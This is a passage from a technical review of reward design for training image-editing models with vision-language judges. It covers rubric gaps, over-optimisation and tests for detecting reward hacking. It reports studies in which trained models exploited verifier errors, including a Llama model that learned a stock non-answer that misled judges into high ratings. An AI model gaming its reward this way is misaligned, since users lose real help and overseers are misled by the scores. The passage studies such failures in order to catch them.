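Writing rubrics adds judge calls, and the number depends on whether the model writes one for each candidate or one for the whole group. For a group of 12 candidates, Ikezogwo and colleagues report 12 calls for error counting and 24 for per-prompt rubrics, because they write a new rubric for every candidate. Writing one rubric for the whole group would reduce the total to 13 and would be fairer, since every candidate would face the same criteria. Judges that compare two edits at a time need more calls for large groups, with 66 needed to compare every pair among 12 edits. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* avoids this by generating only two edits per request.

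A rubric can also leave out something essential. The merged editing rubric in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* has ten themes, including buildings, lighting, materials, text and colour, but none for whether the editor made the requested change. Only the surrounding prompt mentions following the instruction. The rubric also requires that the image "appears naturally captured rather than artificially altered", which would count against the watercolour even if the editor made the edit well.

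Checklists for individual requests can have similar gaps. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the request was to show a balloon inflated beyond its capacity, and the planner described a tightly stretched balloon instead of a burst one. If the checklist writer makes the same mistake, the checklist will have no question about bursting, and the wrong picture can get full marks. Verifier Edit-R1 reduces this risk by instructing the judge to look for problems outside the checklist. A judge that counts faults doesn't need a list in advance, but it still has to detect the faults and treat a missing edit as one. Finding out whether the rubric or the judge missed a problem requires a separate test.

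### Weights that can be wrong

Weights set by a model can vary or be biased, like its other outputs. Kan and colleagues had their judge write five rubrics for each instruction and found that the weights of matching dimensions differed by 0.110 for editing, which they call small. If this is an absolute difference on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about a third of a typical weight and slightly more than the change from 0.5 to 0.6 that ended most of the copying in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. For the bakery sign, raising the execution weight from 0.50 to 0.61 would make the redrawn shopfront score higher than the untouched street.

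Rubrics also depend on which model writes them. Kan and colleagues had Gemini, Claude and GPT models write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons, half of which involved image edits. Two models' rubrics had at least one dimension in common 91.5% of the time, but on average only about half of their dimensions overlapped. Different criteria can support the same preference, so the mismatch isn't necessarily an error. But changing the model that writes the rubric could change what an editor learns, even if the judge stays the same.

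If the model writes a new rubric for every edit in a group, differences in the weights add noise to the ranking. A single rubric for the whole group avoids this, but its ranking may be consistently wrong for that request. As with a judge's bias, this error matters most if the model regularly gives too much weight to the same criterion. A safer design might let a model write the criteria for each request but combine them with a fixed rule, with the requested change as a gate. None of these five papers tested that design on an editor.

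## How can one tell whether the editor serves the user or only the judge?

Even with a rubric written for the request and a gate against copying, a VLM still scores the edits during training. In most papers, another VLM then evaluates the trained editor, often with a similar prompt. If both overrate the same kind of picture, an editor that learns to produce it will get a higher reward and benchmark score without becoming more useful to its users.

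### When the reward and the benchmark share a bias

Over many edits, random scoring errors mostly cancel out, so a benchmark gain has two parts:

gain in score = gain in quality + change in bias

Suppose training raises a benchmark score by 0.30, but 0.20 of that comes from a warm tint that both the training judge and the benchmark judge overrate, so only 0.10 is real improvement. Testing on more requests would make the estimate of the total gain more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two parts.

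The judge used in training and the judge used for benchmarks overlap more in some papers than in others. GPT-4.1 supplies the training reward in *EditThinker*, and the same model scores GEdit-Bench in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* and ImgEdit in *UniWorld-V2*. The overlap is smaller for Zhao and colleagues, who trained with a fine-tuned Qwen judge and used GPT models to score their benchmarks. EditScore falls in between because it learned from GPT-4.1's ratings. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a reward built on another model's ratings inherits that model's blind spots, so two different judges may still make the same mistakes.

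### Over-optimisation

Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage of training when the true reward falls as the measured reward rises.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then trained a language model on a small model's score, the proxy reward. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

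For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at d = 2.7, drops to 0.98 at d = 5, and returns to its starting value of zero at d = 7.4.

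Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold rewards. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Simple random error can't explain the fall. If quality X and error Z are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by

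Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the two variances are equal, half of the measured gain is real. The true gain is smaller than the measured gain, but it never becomes a loss. The gold reward can fall only if the errors are more complex than this, for example if they include a bias that the model learns to exploit.

### One judge for training and three for testing

The strongest test designs also come from research on language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a single judge, the training verifier, decided which ones an answer met. Three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to the same answers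 but did not influence training.

The study's main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the model has just learned. For criterion k, let N be 1 if the verifier gives credit now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let J be 1 if all three outside judges reject that credit. With criterion weights w, the rate is

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

| Training verifier | Agreement with the three judges (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
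|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So by the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the newly earned credit was for criteria that all three outside judges considered unmet. The true rate may be higher, because one lenient judge can keep a case out of the count, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both verifiers.

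The verifier's own score was at or near its maximum at the end of every run, so it did not reveal that one model had started to get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

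Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35% it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. The first type is also a risk in image editing, where a judge may give credit for a compound edit that is only partly done.

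A more accurate verifier can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. To test for such omissions, the researchers had the three outside judges compare the original model with the medical model trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

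The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers met more criteria. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model per setting. An editing rubric that scores the requested change but has no criterion for side effects would have a similar gap.

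The study also proposes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. During training, it correlated with the outside judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. Calculating the gap requires token probabilities, which an autoregressive image editor such as EARL has. A flow-matching editor would need a substitute, and it is unknown whether one would work as well.

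### A gold-standard judge can also be wrong

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-reward design with newer language models. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then used these smaller judges to train other language models, with the expected score as the reward, as in UniWorld Edit-R1.

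With the non-reasoning judges, most of the trained models eventually scored close to the maximum from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either, nor did a rubric written for each question. With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose along with the training reward.

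The judges' accuracy on fixed answers did not predict how well the models trained with them would score by the gold standard. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed more with the gold standard (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100, was 87.8) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9), but models trained with the reasoning judge got much higher gold-standard scores. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, reached 85.1, but the models trained with it failed in the same way as those trained with non-reasoning judges.

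When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned a standard non-answer that misled the judge into rating it highly, and it used this throughout the 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's prompt to catch the trick didn't work. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, and a different scoring format. The model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing questions, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

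Training with the reasoning judges had therefore produced models that satisfied the gold standard without helping users. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have caught the problem, but the experiment doesn't test that. An image editor has less opportunity to influence its judge with text, but it can draw words in the image. In EditJudgeBias, a caption repeating the instruction raised some judges' execution scores.

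Researchers can also study such failures by creating them on purpose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for language models that adds known biases to the verifier, and a system for detecting the resulting behavior in the training outputs. A team training an image editor could, for example, secretly add a small bonus for warm tints to the reward and check whether its evaluation detects the result.

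### What people thought of the trained editors

The UniWorld team asked people to compare its trained version of FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev] with the original and with the stronger Pro version, and to choose which result best followed the instructions and which had the best image quality. Participants preferred the trained editor to the original on both. They also preferred it to Pro for following instructions, but rated Pro slightly higher for image quality. The trained editor got more votes overall.

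This is evidence that the editor became better at following instructions, not only at scoring well. However, *UniWorld-V2* does not report how many people took part or whether they knew which editor had made each picture. The study also did not test preservation, which *CoCoEdit* later measured and found to be weak.

Other teams used people in different ways, and some used them only to check a judge.

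| Paper | What people evaluated | Result for the trained editor |
|---|---|---|
| *UniWorld-V2* | Trained editor, original and Pro version | Better than the original; better than Pro on instructions, slightly worse on quality |
| *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* | Trained editor and original | Win rate 23.2 points above loss rate |
| *CoCoEdit* | Ranking of several editors | Average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.1 for the original |
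| *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning*, which introduces ARRO | ARRO's editor and one trained on EditScore's scores | Preferred in 61% of judgments, against 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Edits in the benchmark for judges | Not tested |
| *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) | 100 edits, to check a VLM's scores | No comparison between editors |
| *When Rubrics Fail* | 25 samples, to check the error count | No comparison with the original editor |

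The missing test matters most for Zhao and colleagues' gated reward, because its small gain on GEdit-Bench could come partly from the scorer's preferences.

### A practical test

Four measurements that require fairly few resources can detect most of the failures described so far, though no single measurement can settle whether an editor serves its users. They work best when the team takes them at several points during training, using requests it has kept out of the training data.

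The first check is to plot a separate curve for each criterion, because a total score can look accurate even when its parts are wrong. This happened in *ImageEdit-R1*, where three people and a VLM scored the same edits with the same prompt.

| | Fulfilment (0–4) | Quality (0–3) | Preservation (0–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.84 | 2.38 | 2.73 | 7.95 |
| VLM | 3.43 | 2.41 | 2.26 | 8.10 |

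The totals differ by only 0.15 because the VLM scored fulfilment too high and preservation too low. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.66, 0.43 and 0.59 on the three criteria.

Separate curves also make trade-offs easier to find. In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, training FLUX.1 Kontext with an early 3-billion-parameter judge raised semantic consistency from 6.27 to 6.52 but lowered perceptual quality from 7.25 to 6.26. The curves should show average scores before group normalisation, because normalisation would hide any drift. Rewards from different judges aren't comparable, though. The stricter judges in the same paper gave lower rewards during training but led to higher evaluation rewards.

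The second measurement is a copy-the-source baseline. The team submits each untouched source picture as if it were an edit and scores it with the training reward, the benchmark and any other judge in use. This would show, before any training, that an equal-weight sum gives an unchanged picture a score of 0.5. During training, the team can track how often the editor's output scores higher than the copy for the same request.

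A matching baseline for over-editing would be a picture with the requested change but everything else redrawn. The test set should also include a few requests for which the source is already correct, such as removing a dog from a photograph without one, because an evaluation that always penalises copies will score those cases wrongly.

The third is a held-out judge, which should come from a different developer than the training judge and the model that labelled its training data. It should score the edits once with the training rubric and once with a plain question about which picture better serves the request. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why both are necessary. If the criteria are yes-or-no questions, as in *DDA-Thinker*, the team can also calculate the exploitation rate.

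A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a good held-out judge. In *$R^2$LR*, versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged preservation well. But on pairs of reference-based edits that people scored differently, they agreed with people only 48% to 55% of the time on following the instruction and 44% to 48% on matching the reference image. Ties count as errors, so these models aren't necessarily worse than guessing, but they would be poor judges of execution on such edits. The team should first check the held-out judge against people, one criterion at a time, using edits from the trained editor.

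The last test is a blind human comparison of the trained editor with the original editor. People should see the source picture, the instruction and the two edits, unlabeled and in random order. They should be able to declare a tie, and to say separately whether each edit made the requested change and whether it damaged anything else. They need to see the source because without it an unchanged copy or a well-drawn replacement scene may look like the better picture.

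The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the effect. If the trained editor's true win rate is 60% with ties excluded, about 190 independent, untied comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate is 55%, about 780 are needed. Ten people judging the same picture don't count as ten independent comparisons, so it's better to add requests than raters.

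Together, the four measurements can point to a cause:

| Pattern as training continues | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Consistency rises while execution falls | The editor is drifting toward copying |
| The training judge's scores rise, but a held-out judge's scores with the same rubric don't | The editor is exploiting the training judge's errors |
| The held-out judge prefers the trained editor with the rubric and the original without it | The rubric lacks a criterion or weights it badly |
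| Every judge prefers the trained editor, but people prefer the original | The judges share a bias |

### How strong should a retouch be?

People sometimes disagree about an edit because they want different things. "Smooth my skin" leaves the amount open, and "make the room brighter" could mean opening the curtains or turning the room white. An edit can meet every criterion in the rubric and still be far too strong for the person who asked for it. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compression that gives different behaviors the same score, so a welcome retouch and an embarrassing one could easily be scored the same.

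The scoring prompt often defines a good edit without input from users. For changes along a range, such as "fat to thin", the prompt in Verifier Edit-R1 requires a "significant change" unless the instruction gives an amount. This is a reasonable way to catch edits that barely change anything, but it also teaches the editor that a strong edit is the safe response to a vague request. The prompt also tells the judge to check whether the size of the edit is appropriate, but the judge has only its own estimate of what most people would want.

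The judge's written reasoning about the Chinese-style garage contains the same uncertainty. The question "Perhaps the user wanted the vehicle appearance to remain unchanged?" appears before the judge accepts the altered cars. A user who had asked for a new setting for their own two cars might have given the edit a 2 instead of a 7.

Even a more accurate judge can't represent two opposite wishes with one score. Suppose half the users want a retouch of strength 0.2 and half want 0.8, and each user's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the strength they wanted and the strength they got. Average dissatisfaction is lowest at 0.5, which no user wanted. If the judge requires an obvious change, training may settle near 0.8 and badly disappoint the users who wanted 0.2.

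Benchmarks for judges tend to leave out such cases. Verifier Edit-R1 let annotators mark two edits as equally good or as having no clear winner, and excluded those pairs from both the preference training and the accuracy test. This makes the test cleaner, but it probably also removes requests on which tastes differ. A judge's 82% accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well it would choose the strength of a retouch.

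A better test would have the person who wrote the instruction, rather than a separate annotator, choose among versions of the same edit at different strengths or adjust a slider until satisfied. If these choices vary widely, the editor should offer a strength setting, as InstructPix2Pix does, or return several versions. A team could also record how often people in everyday use keep the first result, undo it, or ask again for something "more subtle". These signals are imperfect because people also keep pictures they are too busy to fix, but they come from the users whose wishes the judge is meant to predict.
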